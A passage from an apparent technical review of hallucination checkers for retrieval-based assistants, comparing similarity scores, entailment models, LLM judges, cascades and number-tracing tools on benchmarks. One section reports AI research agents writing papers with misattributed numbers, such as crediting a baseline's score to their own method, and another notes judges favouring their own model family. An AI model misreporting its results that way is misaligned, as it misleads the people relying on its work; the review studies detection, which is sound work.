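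RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors occurred in texts that models wrote without being told to make mistakes, and people marked the faulty words. The false alarm rate was 87.7%, hardly better than the 94.5% expected from flagging the same share of answers at random. Because the rate was measured on only 65 true answers, it could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 95%, but even 77% is far too high to use. The WikiBio rate of about half is a very rough estimate, because about 92% of its 238 biographies contain errors, leaving only roughly 19 on which to measure false alarms.

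Sinha also suggests that similarity checks will fail more often as models improve, because better models make more plausible mistakes. That may be true, but the results for GPT-3 and ChatGPT come from different collections with different tasks. Within RAGTruth, false alarm rates were almost the same for models from OpenAI (89%), Meta (86%) and Mistral (88%).

### Marin's opposite result on the same benchmark

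In the same month, Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, reported large differences between true and false answers in HaluEval, using ordinary embeddings. The index measures whether an answer lies closer to the question or to the retrieved text. If θ is the angle between two embeddings, r the answer, q the question and c the retrieved text, then

SGI = θ(r, q) ÷ θ(r, c).

An index above 1 means the answer is closer to the retrieved text than to the question, and an index below 1 means the reverse. Marin proposes that a model making something up tends to restate the question instead of using the retrieved text. Across 5,000 examples and five embedding models, true answers averaged 1.19 and false ones 0.91.

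Researchers often summarise this kind of separation with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Marin's index averaged 0.81, which seems hard to reconcile with a false alarm rate of 100%.

Both can be true, because the AUC averages over all pairs of true and false answers, while a 95% catch rate depends on the false answers that are hardest to detect. Suppose a checker scores 100 true and 100 false answers. Eighty of the false answers are off topic, and the checker scores them as more suspicious than any true answer. The other 20 are near-true claims like the heating answer, and it scores them as less suspicious than 95 of the true ones. Of the 10,000 pairs, the checker ranks 80 × 100 + 20 × 5 = 8,100 correctly, which is an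 AUC of 0.81.

A threshold that catches only those 80 false answers raises no false alarms. To catch 95 false answers, the operator has to lower the threshold far enough to flag 15 of the near-true claims, and it then also flags at least 95 of the 100 true answers.

These numbers are invented, and the two studies used different scores, so this example can't prove that HaluEval has exactly that shape. Still, an AUC of 0.81 is no reason to expect a checker to be usable at a high catch rate. Operators most need to know the false alarm rate at the chosen threshold, which a vendor who quotes only an AUC has left out.

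Marin's index would do little for the hall committee in any case, because a question about the heating vote is very close to Record B. The angles obey the triangle inequality, so θ(r, q) can't differ from θ(r, c) by more than θ(q, c), the angle between the question and the text. When the question and text are close together, the index stays near 1 unless the answer lies very close to one of them. Marin found the expected pattern, with an AUC of 0.72 for the third of examples where question and text were closest and 0.83 where they were furthest apart.

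The index also failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where its AUC was 0.478. The false claim that the seasons come from the Earth's changing distance from the Sun is as much about the seasons as the true claim that they come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. Marin concludes that the index measures whether an answer engages with a topic, not whether it is accurate.

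A later paper, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), generalizes this limit. It predicts that embeddings should detect an answer that uses unrelated vocabulary, but not one that puts the wrong fact in the right kind of sentence. For a question about Australia's capital, "Sydney" and "Canberra" should look equally good.

To test this without HaluEval's quirks, Marín had a non-expert answer 212 questions from memory and kept true and false answers to similar lengths. Plain similarity to the question favoured the true answer in 69% to 78% of pairs, compared with 88% to 97% on HaluEval. The rate was 56.9% in subjects where answers follow a template, such as programming, and 87.8% in subjects that call for explanations of how something works. One person wrote all the false answers, so the exact rates may not carry over. Meeting minutes also follow a template, so similarity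 probably works poorly on them too.

Marín's claim that this kind of checker cannot, even in principle, catch a wrong fact in the right kind of sentence is too strong for embeddings in general. Marín presents the prediction as a working hypothesis without a formal proof, and Frias's best models separated many reversals once wording was equal. Marín also compared answers with questions, whereas a verification layer can compare them with a record, which gives it more information to check against.

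Marin's detailed results should also be read with some caution. The 2025 paper finds that false answers in HaluEval lie closer to the question than true ones do, but the 2026 paper finds the true answer closer in most pairs from the same benchmark. The 2026 paper also repeats figures from the earlier one but attributes them to different embedding models. HaluEval's true and false answers differ in length and authorship, which affects the results of both papers, as it does Sinha's.

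Marin's work supports using similarity to decide which answers a person should look at first, particularly long ones that mostly restate the question, but Sinha's work is evidence against using it to decide which answers are safe. Neither study measured how often a checker misses a claim with one wrong detail. The tests by Deng, Frias and Ralev are a better guide to that, because they changed only a single number, word or role.

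### What similarity is still good for

Similarity is a good way to find the record that a claim should agree with. The wrong vote barely changes the heating answer's embedding, so a search with the whole claim should still return Record B near the top. The same insensitivity to errors makes cosine similarity a poor way to check the claim. Ralev and colleagues recommend using cosine similarity to collect a short list of candidates, then a separate method to compare each candidate with the claim in detail.

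A similarity check can also catch answers that are off the subject. Sinha's result on swapped answers, with no false alarms, is the best case, and a committee should expect worse results on its own archive. Still, if no record is even loosely similar to a claim, the claim is probably either absent from the minutes or about something the search failed to find. The committee can set a low threshold for this purpose, so that a correct answer in unusual words passes. Passing then shows only that an answer is about something in the records, so the layer should not label it "supported".

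The same caution applies to similarity thresholds elsewhere in the system, which an operator may not know about. Frias found that LangChain, another popular toolkit, has a filter that removes a retrieved passage as redundant if its similarity to another is at least 0.95. In tests, between 20% and 90% of the time, depending on the embedding model, the filter dropped a passage that disagreed with the one it kept. In a village archive, the filter could remove a correction to the minutes and leave the mistake.

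Some assistants also save money by storing answers and reusing them when a new question is similar enough to an earlier one, with a typical similarity threshold of 0.8. "How close was the vote on the roof?" and "How close was the vote on the heating?" could easily score higher. A member who asked about the heating would then get the roof vote, "7 to 4", even though the model had answered the roof question correctly and never received the heating question.

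## Checking with entailment models and language-model judges

A similarity search can find Record B, but another program has to compare it with the heating answer. An entailment model can do this by estimating whether one text implies another. An operator can also use a language model as a judge, by asking it whether the record supports the claim. Both read the claim and the record together, so they can detect that one has "7 to 4" where the other has "6 to 5". They catch most unsupported claims but do much worse on claims that are wrong in only one detail.

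### What goes in and what comes out

An entailment model takes a record and a claim and returns the probabilities that the record implies the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For Record B and the heating answer, a good model might return 3%, 94% and 3%. The verification layer passes the claim if the first probability reaches a threshold.

A judge takes the same two texts plus an instruction, such as to use only the record and to answer "supported" or "unsupported", with or without reasons. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) built HalluGuard, a small judge that returns a label and a justification citing the document. In one example, the document is a news item about Apple shares reaching a record high after strong international sales. It contradicts the claim that the shares fell sharply. It neither supports nor contradicts the claim that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets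 helped, because it doesn't mention the iPhone X or emerging markets. HalluGuard labels both claims "hallucinated", so an operator has to read the justifications to tell contradicted claims from ones the document doesn't address.

An entailment model or judge, unlike an embedding model, has every word of both texts in its input, and its attention heads can link the vote in the claim to the vote in the record. GPT-4o-mini had this advantage over the similarity scores in Sinha's test but still missed a third of the false answers.

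The disadvantage is that the model has to run separately for each pair of texts. Comparing one claim with all 647 Ann Arbor comments in VoicesView would take 647 runs, so a checking layer normally uses similarity to choose a few records first. If it chooses both Record A and Record B, a judge may accept the heating answer because "7 to 4" appears in its input.

### From MiniCheck to decision models

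Early checkers adapted general entailment models. SummaC, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, scored each sentence of a summary against each sentence of its source and combined the scores. Developers had few labelled errors on which to train specialised checkers, so the 2024 MiniCheck project used GPT-4 to write examples. The small models trained on these examples matched GPT-4 at the task for much less money.

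The same team assembled LLM-AggreFact, now the standard test for this kind of checker. It combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. Its leaderboard ranks checkers by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + (1 − false alarm rate)) ÷ 2.

The leaderboard calculates this for each dataset and averages the 11 results. A checker that flags every claim or passes every claim scores 50%.

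HalluGuard is a checking model that gives written reasons for its labels. It has 4 billion weights, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. To train it, Bergeron and colleagues had a larger model write a supported or unsupported claim about each of about 86,000 web documents. A large model and a tiny one then labelled each claim and explained why, and HalluGuard learned to prefer the large model's responses. It scored 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact, close to GPT-4o's 75.9% but below the 77.4% scored by a MiniCheck model with 7 billion weights. On the RAGTruth part of the test, it caught 984 of 1,266 unsupported claims (77.7%) and accepted 90.7% of the supported ones.

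With its reasoning switched off, HalluGuard's overall score fell to 67.6%. Reasoning probably helps, but the scoring also counted incorrectly formatted answers as errors. The tiny model used in training scored 35.0%, well below random guessing, so format errors must have strongly affected at least some of the results.

In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed list and return a probability for it, without writing any text. In November five of them held the top places on the leaderboard: Bespoke Labs' Nimble, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1-ultra. They scored 78.5% to 79.5%, only about two points above the MiniCheck model.

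Price and speed have improved far more than accuracy. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol, a general model from OpenAI. The decision models cost 0.5% to 10% as much as gpt-6-sol and answered in 0.22 to 0.62 seconds, while gpt-6-sol took 1.6 to 2.6 seconds. At that speed, a checking layer can check an answer before the user sees it, with little delay.

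### Equal scores, different errors

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so checkers with very different rates can get the same score. Liu and colleagues tested models on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, and three of them scored within 0.2 points of one another.

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 82.7% | 68.5% | 3.2% |
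| Jev | 82.5% | 79.4% | 14.4% |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 94.1% | 28.8% |

Decider missed nearly a third of the answers with unsupported content. The general model, gpt-6-sol, missed about one in seventeen but flagged more than a quarter of the good answers. An operator choosing by the first column would see little difference between the two. The ranking also changes with the task. gpt-6-luna had the highest balanced accuracy of the six models on fabricated facts, 82.7%, but scored 64.0% on RAGTruth.

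### GauntletScore

Hobbs and Hinson combined several models, which they call readers, in GauntletScore, a checker that their company, Genstrata, sells. Readers A and B are fast commercial decision models, and Reader C is a slower, more expensive general model. Each comes from a different provider. GauntletScore checks a claim in five steps.

1. A fast model works out what kind of claim it is and what needs checking.
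2. The engine puts each part of the claim to the readers as a question with a fixed set of answers. For the heating answer, one question might be whether the document gives the vote as 7 to 4.
3. It stores every answer in a ledger, with the reader, the source and the strength of the answer.
4. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score. A claim holds only if its parts hold.
5. Reader C checks the claim too, unless Readers A and B both find it supported with high confidence. A contradiction counts only if two readers agree on it, and a weighted vote settles other disagreements.

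The formula in the fourth step is Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer if the claim is supported ÷ chance of it if the claim is unsupported).

The engine starts at even odds. Suppose a reader answers "yes" four times as often for supported claims as for unsupported ones. One "yes" moves the odds to 4 to 1. A second "yes", from another reader with the same track record, moves them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. These numbers are invented, because Hobbs and Hinson keep the real ones secret. The engine limits how far any one answer can move the odds, so a single very confident reader can't decide the result. It also counts evidence from the same origin only once, because counting it twice would move the odds much too far.

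Hobbs and Hinson chose GauntletScore's rules on a separate part of LLM-AggreFact, froze the engine and then ran it once on all 29,320 test claims from the 11 datasets. It scored 79.51%, and the best published system, a version of Nimble, scored 79.45%. The 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so this difference is within the margin of error, but the catch rates differ much more.

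| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.85% |
| Reader B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.34% |
| GauntletScore | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.51% |

The fast readers miss a third of the unsupported claims. GauntletScore misses less than a quarter, but it wrongly flags about 18% of supported claims, compared with about 11% for Reader A. Part of this difference may arise simply because GauntletScore is stricter. Hobbs and Hinson counted a reader's probability of 0.5 or more as a pass, and Reader A would also have caught more unsupported claims at a higher threshold. The 1.66-point rise in balanced accuracy is a fairer measure of what GauntletScore's additional components contribute.

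The full engine may add very little for someone who can afford the best reader. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Reader C alone scored 79.63% after a single reading and the engine scored 80.00%, a gap that could easily be chance. Reader C caught slightly more unsupported claims than the engine but also wrongly flagged slightly more supported ones. The engine sent four claims in five to Reader C, so it can't have saved much money. Hobbs and Hinson removed the spending figures from the files they released.

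The stored answers let an operator see which part of a claim failed and why, and they let Hobbs and Hinson trace every mistake to the step where it occurred. When Readers A and B both confidently passed a claim, they were right 98.7% of the time, but 74 unsupported claims got through this way. A rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. These results suggest that comparing numbers is harder than it sounds, though the rule could still have been worthwhile because unsupported claims are rarer in the test.

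The benchmark supplied a document with every claim, so it didn't test whether the engine could find the right document. The test labels are public, so any of the models, including competitors', may have been trained on them.

### Summaries with one wrong detail

One of the 11 datasets, AggreFact-CNN, contains errors similar to the heating error. Each claim is a summary, several sentences long, of a full-length news article, and the unsupported summaries are mostly right with one wrong detail. Of the 558 summaries, 57 are unsupported. Reader A caught 21 of them, Reader B 19 and GauntletScore 33.

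Reader A passed nearly all the summaries, including 97.4% of the supported ones. The errors that GauntletScore caught and Reader A missed were mostly swapped sides, wrong times or quantities, or writers the article never names.

GauntletScore had a balanced accuracy of 76.45% here, compared with 70.1% for the next best system on the leaderboard. The six systems with the highest overall averages scored only 63.9% to 67.8%, so a good average is a poor guide to how a checker handles a single wrong detail. Reader C alone again did nearly as well, scoring 75.0% on a sample where the engine scored 77.1%.

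These figures are rough because there were only 57 cases. Catching 33 is consistent with a true rate of about 45% to 70%, and catching 21 with a rate of about 25% to 50%. AI agents, not people, sorted the errors into kinds. Even if GauntletScore leads by as much as it appears to, it still missed 24 of the 57 cases.

### Why checkers miss them

Reading a whole text at once is part of the problem. GauntletScore was right about 15 of the CNN summaries that Reader A got wrong, and eight of those depended on checking one sentence at a time, which left fewer correct details around the error. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* suggests that splitting the text matters most for small models. Averaged over four collections, a small MiniCheck model scored 68.8% on separate claims and 62.5% on whole summaries. GPT-4o scored 73.0% on lists of claims and higher on whole summaries,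 at 76.6% or 77.4% depending on the prompt. The wording of the prompts also differed, so splitting may not explain all of GPT-4o's change. Splitting also has the risks already described, and it is sensible to split no further than single sentences, as long as each one names the event it describes.

Long sources make checking harder too. Reader A scored 80.2% on documents under 200 words and 74.7% on those of 800 words or more, although the mix of datasets changes with length. The evidence for a claim can also be spread across several passages. For example, the June minutes might approve the heating and the July minutes might give the final cost of "the work approved on 11 June". Neither passage alone implies that the heating cost that much, so an entailment model that reads one passage at a time will leave the claim open. In *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG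 System*, Yang and Huang (2026) group related pieces of the retrieved documents first, so that a small entailment model gets them together.

A judge can also fill a gap in the record from its own knowledge. In 84 of the FaithBench summaries, people found only "benign" additions, which were true but absent from the article. Even with guidance from human labels, OpenAI's o3-mini passed 50 of them. A judge has no information about the village hall's votes beyond the record, but it may well have learned the usual hire rules for British village halls and accept them as this hall's rules.

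*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measures how much a judge depends on getting the right source. In one test, a judge checked 400 RAGTruth answers containing 562 marked errors. By a lenient standard for what counted as finding an error, it found 514 with the source and 366 without it. Judges without the source also flagged 73% to 80% of the text in answers that had no errors, so they probably found many of the errors by chance. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a leading model without the source scored about 12 points lower in balanced accuracy than a mid-range model with it. Finding the right record is therefore likely to help more than using a bigger judge. Summaries of long documents were an exception, since having the source raised the judge's score only from 0.689 to 0.700.

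### Errors that models share

A second checker helps only if it catches claims the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 20% of unsupported claims and their misses are independent, only 4% of those claims will get past both, but in practice checkers tend to miss the same ones.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Both researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product includes claim checking. The models' balanced accuracy was almost equal, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra. Jev was wrong about 100 claims and Astra about 107. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about roughly 22 of the same claims (100 × 107 ÷ 495), but they were both wrong about 66.

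Their counts also show what an operator would gain by running both models and flagging a claim if either objects.

| Checker | Unsupported claims caught, of 198 | Supported claims flagged, of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 152 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 170 | 79 |
| Flag if either objects | 174 | 91 |

Adding Jev to Astra catches four more unsupported claims and wrongly flags twelve more supported ones.

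Some shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, which would make two correct models appear to share an error. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found signs of this in a related task, marking essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. They took 84 of Jev's most confident errors and asked three general models for a verdict on each. The general models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. But among items marked by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the markers disagreed. The remaining overlap is harder to attribute to labelling mistakes, and more expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors almost as often.

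The problem extends beyond Jev. Rao and Callison-Burch cite a study by Kim and others (2025) of more than 350 models, in which larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. They also cite Goel and others (2025), who found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Shared training data is one likely cause. Perplexity's Decider, for example, learned partly from labels that an OpenAI model wrote.

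Correlation sharply reduces the value of a large panel. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this concern to panels that check facts without a source. It looks for false claims that all the judges miss together, and sends a panel's riskiest approvals to a checker that does have the source.

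A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families choose between pairs of answers. After allowing for quality, judges preferred their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and changing which models were on the panel changed 18.5% of the results. Checking a claim is a different task, but picking a checker from a different company than the assistant's model is an easy precaution.

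### Labelled examples for the judge

A judge does much better when it is given errors that people have marked in other answers drawn from the same source. Vectara used this idea to build FaithJudge, the grader for its newer leaderboard. Each article in FaithBench has summaries by ten models. To grade one summary, FaithJudge gives the judge the article and the other nine summaries, with the faulty passages that people marked in each.

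This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%, and GPT-4o's from 65.9% to 79.5%. These are large gains on such a hard test. With the examples, o3-mini caught 81% of the summaries with unwanted content and accepted 87% of the consistent ones. The examples probably help because models tend to make the same mistakes about the same article, and the marked summaries show the judge where those mistakes are. A vote among several judges with the same examples scored 80% to 81%, below o3-mini alone.

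People have to label several answers for every source, which is practical for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles for years but doesn't help when someone asks about a set of minutes for the first time. A committee could still label answers to its ten most common questions. If someone has marked "7 to 4" as wrong in three old answers about the heating, the judge can check the fourth much more easily.

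### Panels of models

RAIM, a system by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), tries to get more from a panel than a simple vote does. As Hobbs and Hinson describe it, RAIM combines ten small open judges, with 4 to 9 billion weights each, by logistic regression:

probability that a claim is supported = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s₁ + … + w₁₀s₁₀)).

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the judges' scores, and the method learns the weights w from labelled examples. A regression can give little weight to a judge that mostly repeats another's verdicts, whereas a vote would count it in full. RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a leading model, at about one sixty-fourth of the price. The operator has to run ten models and label enough claims to learn the weights.

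Simple voting has a poorer record. A majority vote among Liu and colleagues' three best decision models scored about one point higher than the best single model on factual errors, but it did worse than the best model on RAGTruth, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Running the third model only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts for about half the price.

### Passing uncertain claims to a stronger model

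A cascade checks every claim with a cheap model and passes only the uncertain ones to an expensive model. If the cheap model's probability that a claim is supported is p, its confidence in its verdict is the larger of p and 1 − p. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the cascade would accept the cheap model's verdict at p = 0.95 or p = 0.03 and pass the claim on at p = 0.6.

Do Rosario and Atef calculated how a cascade from Jev to GPT-6 Astra would have performed on their 495 claims. They chose the threshold using some of the claims and applied it to the rest. On average, the cascade would have sent about 30% of the remaining claims to GPT-6 Astra.

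| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Catch rate | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 76.8% | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 80.8% | $2.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 73.8% | 85.9% | $8.93 |

The cascade costs a third as much as Astra but lets through more unsupported claims. The differences in balanced accuracy are too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. Sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random cost $2.81 and scored 73.4%, which the researchers also couldn't distinguish from Astra's own score. So the saving came from using Astra less often, and there is no firm evidence that Jev's confidence picked the right claims to send.

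In pairs of one correct and one incorrect verdict, Jev assigned higher confidence to the correct one 72% of the time. But a cascade doesn't recheck high-confidence verdicts, so it misses any errors among them. Liu and colleagues found that most of their decision models made 10% to 30% of their errors at a confidence of 90% or more. Near-true claims probably cause some such errors, because nearly everything in them matches the record.

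Liu and colleagues got better results by passing claims between cheap models, starting with the most accurate decision model and sending its least certain cases to another. On RAGTruth this scored 84.6%, compared with 82.7% for gpt-6-sol, and cost at most about 3% as much. They chose the models and the best settings on the data used for scoring, which inflates the result, but choosing the settings on separate data lowered the scores by at most half a point. Rao and Callison-Burch had less success in their marking task, where no cascade that started with Jev and passed claims to a fast general model beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points.

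The price difference hardly matters for a small community. A village hall assistant that makes 1,000 claims a month could have Astra check all of them for about $9. Cascades are for operators with thousands of users. Those operators could also choose which claims to pass on based on subject, such as every claim about a vote or a sum of money, instead of relying on the cheap model's confidence.

### Altered versions of a claim

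*MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) checks a claim by changing it and seeing whether the verdict changes as it should. One model splits the answer into claims, and another writes several versions of each. Half reword the claim with synonyms, and half reverse its meaning. A judge then compares each version with the retrieved passages. If the claim is supported, the passages should imply the rewordings and contradict the reversals. The judge's verdict on each version carries a penalty.

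| Judge's verdict | Penalty for a rewording | Penalty for an opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the passages | 0 | 1 |
| Not sure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contradicted by the passages | 1 | 0 |

A claim's score is its average penalty, and an answer's score is that of its worst claim, so good claims can't offset a bad one. The researchers used a threshold of 0.5.

The researchers tested 26 versions of the method on 67 answers drawn from 23 private company documents. Of these answers, 31 contained unsupported content. Over five runs, the best version caught about 30 of the 31 on average and raised about three false alarms. This is a strong result, but the sample is very small, and the researchers picked the best version using the same 67 answers. That version also takes a lot of computation, because it writes ten variants of every claim and has four models judge each variant, for a total of 40 verdicts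 per claim. A version with one judge did almost as well with ten verdicts per claim.

This scoring can miss claims that are nearly true. Suppose the claim is "The committee voted 7 to 4 to replace the heating", and the judge checks every version correctly against Record B. The record contradicts both rewordings, so each gets a penalty of 1. It also contradicts the opposites, which might be "The committee voted 7 to 4 to keep the old heating" and "The committee rejected new heating by 7 votes to 4", so they get no penalty and the average is 0.5. The swimming pool claim also scores 0.5, because the judge can neither confirm nor rule out any version of it. The paper says to flag scores above 0.5 in one place and scores of 0.5 or more in another. If only scores above 0.5 are flagged, both false claims pass. An operator who tries this method should set the threshold lower, at 0.3 or 0.4.

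The opposites fail here because they reverse the decision, which the assistant had right, and keep the vote count the same. Changing the vote count would be a better test. If the layer submits versions of the claim in which the heating passed by 7 to 4, 6 to 5 and 8 to 3, a judge with the right record should accept only 6 to 5.

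## Checking that a name, number or date belongs to the record it is credited to

To catch the error in the heating answer, a program has to test whether the 7 to 4 vote belongs to the heating decision. A simple search of the records would pass every detail of the answer, since even "7 to 4" appears in the minutes.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often a wrong number is a real one from somewhere else. They used a public benchmark in which nine AI agents each ran experiments and wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. The benchmark's automatic judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions for integrity, and people often call such failures fabrication. Because the benchmark released the agents' working files, the researchers could look for each number's origin.

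The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, not results. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result the paper described and 53 were unsupported. In 47 of those 53 cases, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. The other six may not have been invented, since an agent may have calculated a value without saving it. The sample deliberately included extra numbers that were easy to trace, and after correcting for this the researchers put the share of misattributions at 81%.

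One paper credited its proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that came from a run of the baseline method. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, but the only matching line recorded a step that took 1.57 seconds. Other papers reported a standard deviation as an average, or one run's result as the average of three runs.

A check that searched the files for each value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of numbers that the researchers had altered to make them wrong, presumably because the files contain so many values that almost any number appears somewhere in them.

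A strong judge, Claude Opus 5.5, did better but still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The researchers gave it the same evidence as the human labellers, which was the text around each number and the three best-matching entries from the files. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers and rejected all six that had no source.

### Testing the link between a number and its label

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that uses no language model. It collects each number in a paper with the words around it or, if the number is in a table, with its row label, column heading and caption. It also collects the values in the agent's result files, with labels such as the file name and field name. It then applies three tests.

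1. The value in the file must round to the number in the paper. For example, 0.87487 matches 0.8749.
2. The words around the number must overlap with the entry's label. The checker ignores bulk data, scores each remaining match with the formula below and keeps the best, which must reach 0.12.
3. The number must beat its decoys, which are up to ten nearby values that the checker puts in its place. For 0.8749 they include 0.8747 and 0.8751. If a decoy also matches an entry and scores as high, the original match may be a coincidence.

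The score in the second test is

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both texts together × words around the number).

It rises with the number of shared words and falls when a long, general label would overlap with almost anything.

In one paper, an agent wrote that a measure of entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better one, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, a component that compresses data. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the checker left the number uncertified. A simple search would have accepted it, because the value appeared 24 times in the files. The human labellers agreed with both of the checker's decisions.

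The two later tests guard against different errors. Adding the word score to the value search raised the share of accepted numbers that were correct from 77% to 92%. The decoys didn't raise that share further, but they cut the acceptance rate for deliberately altered numbers from 18.9% to 1.3%. They also reduced the number of correct results certified from 95 to 78.

### What the checker certified and what it missed

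The full checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were correct. The other 7 were among the 53 unsupported numbers, of which Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19.

The drawback is that the check left 126 numbers uncertified, 80 of which were traceable. An operator who treated "uncertified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right. The researchers examined 37 of the 80. In 18 cases, a different entry scored higher than the correct one. In 13, the score was slightly too low, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the words about the others reduced the overlap. In the last six, decoys matched equally well, as happens in large tables of similar results.

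The researchers also compared several methods on 129 numbers that they hadn't used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 33 |
| Embedding similarity | 21 | 20 | 1 |
| Embedding similarity with decoys | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 11 |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| Checker and Claude Opus 5.5 agree | 52 | 51 | 1 |

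The embedding versions replace the count of shared words with cosine similarity. They did worse because the meaning of a label can depend on its exact letters. In "rel_l2_std", only the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from an average.

Requiring the checker and the judge to agree removed five of the checker's six wrong acceptances without losing any correct ones. With only 52 numbers, the true error rate could still be as high as 10%. Among the numbers the checker left uncertified, the judge accepted 50 and was right about 40, so it can help sort those numbers for a person.

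The researchers then ran the checker on 99 submissions. It certified 76% and 63% of the numbers from two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% of those from the other seven. The benchmark's judge had given one of the seven, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5, a high integrity score, yet the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The judge applied only two or three number-tracing criteria per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that the agent's headline numbers were right while many of the others were harder to trace. A checking layer that checks only the most prominent figure in an answer could miss errors in the same way.

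All these results depend on labels made by two members of the research team, who worked without seeing the checker's verdicts. The two largely agreed with each other, but when one relabelled 20 earlier numbers, only 15 labels stayed the same.

### What carries over to an assistant

The agents in that benchmark produced their own records, in which nearly every value had a label. An assistant that answers from minutes works with prose somebody else wrote, so the 81% figure may not apply to it.

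*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that answered 540 questions by searching 2,163 company filings and related documents, and cited their sources. An automatic scorer tested whether each number's digits matched the source, and separately whether the number referred to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope. The researchers call a claim that passes the first test and fails the second "right number, wrong account".

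Between 5% and 15% of each model's scored claims had this error, which accounted for 68% to 82% of the model's failing claims. When asked how many shares of one company the Point72 group held, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, but that was the number held by one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645. On questions about groups, about 91% of claims had the right digits, but fewer than half had the right meaning.

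The category is broad, because it includes unit mistakes and correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Leaving out claims that failed only because a correct calculation gave the wrong result lowers the range to 54–72%. A financial analyst who reviewed 152 failing claims put 131 of them in the category. So misattribution is also a major problem for assistants that retrieve and cite records, at least when questions involve easily confused figures.

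The checker itself needs more adaptation. It ignores whole numbers, because in research papers they are mostly counts and years, so it would skip both "7 to 4" and "£14,800". Suppose a programmer changes it to treat a vote count as one value. The relevant words in the heating answer are "June", "2021", "committee", "voted", "replace", "hall" and "heating". Record A has seven comparable words and shares three of them, "committee", "voted" and "hall". The two texts have eleven distinct words between them, so Record A scores

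3 ÷ √(11 × 7) = 0.34.

That is nearly three times the threshold, because minutes use the same few words for every decision. The decoys still catch the error because, with eleven voters, one of them is "6 to 5". That decoy matches Record B, which shares all seven words and scores 1, so the checker doesn't certify "7 to 4".

Decoys would not catch a misattributed price so easily. If the assistant wrote that the heating cost £18,400, Record A would again score 0.34, and decoys a few hundred pounds higher or lower would match nothing, so the checker would certify the false price. Better decoys for minutes would be the prices of the committee's other decisions, since an assistant is likely to confuse these.

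### Exact checks on sources, names and numbers

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, takes a different approach, in which the model has to declare what each claim relies on. In the test, one program worked out the best credit cards for a household and a language model explained the choice. Along with each claim, the model listed its type and the sources, names and numbers behind it. A claim then had to pass four gates:

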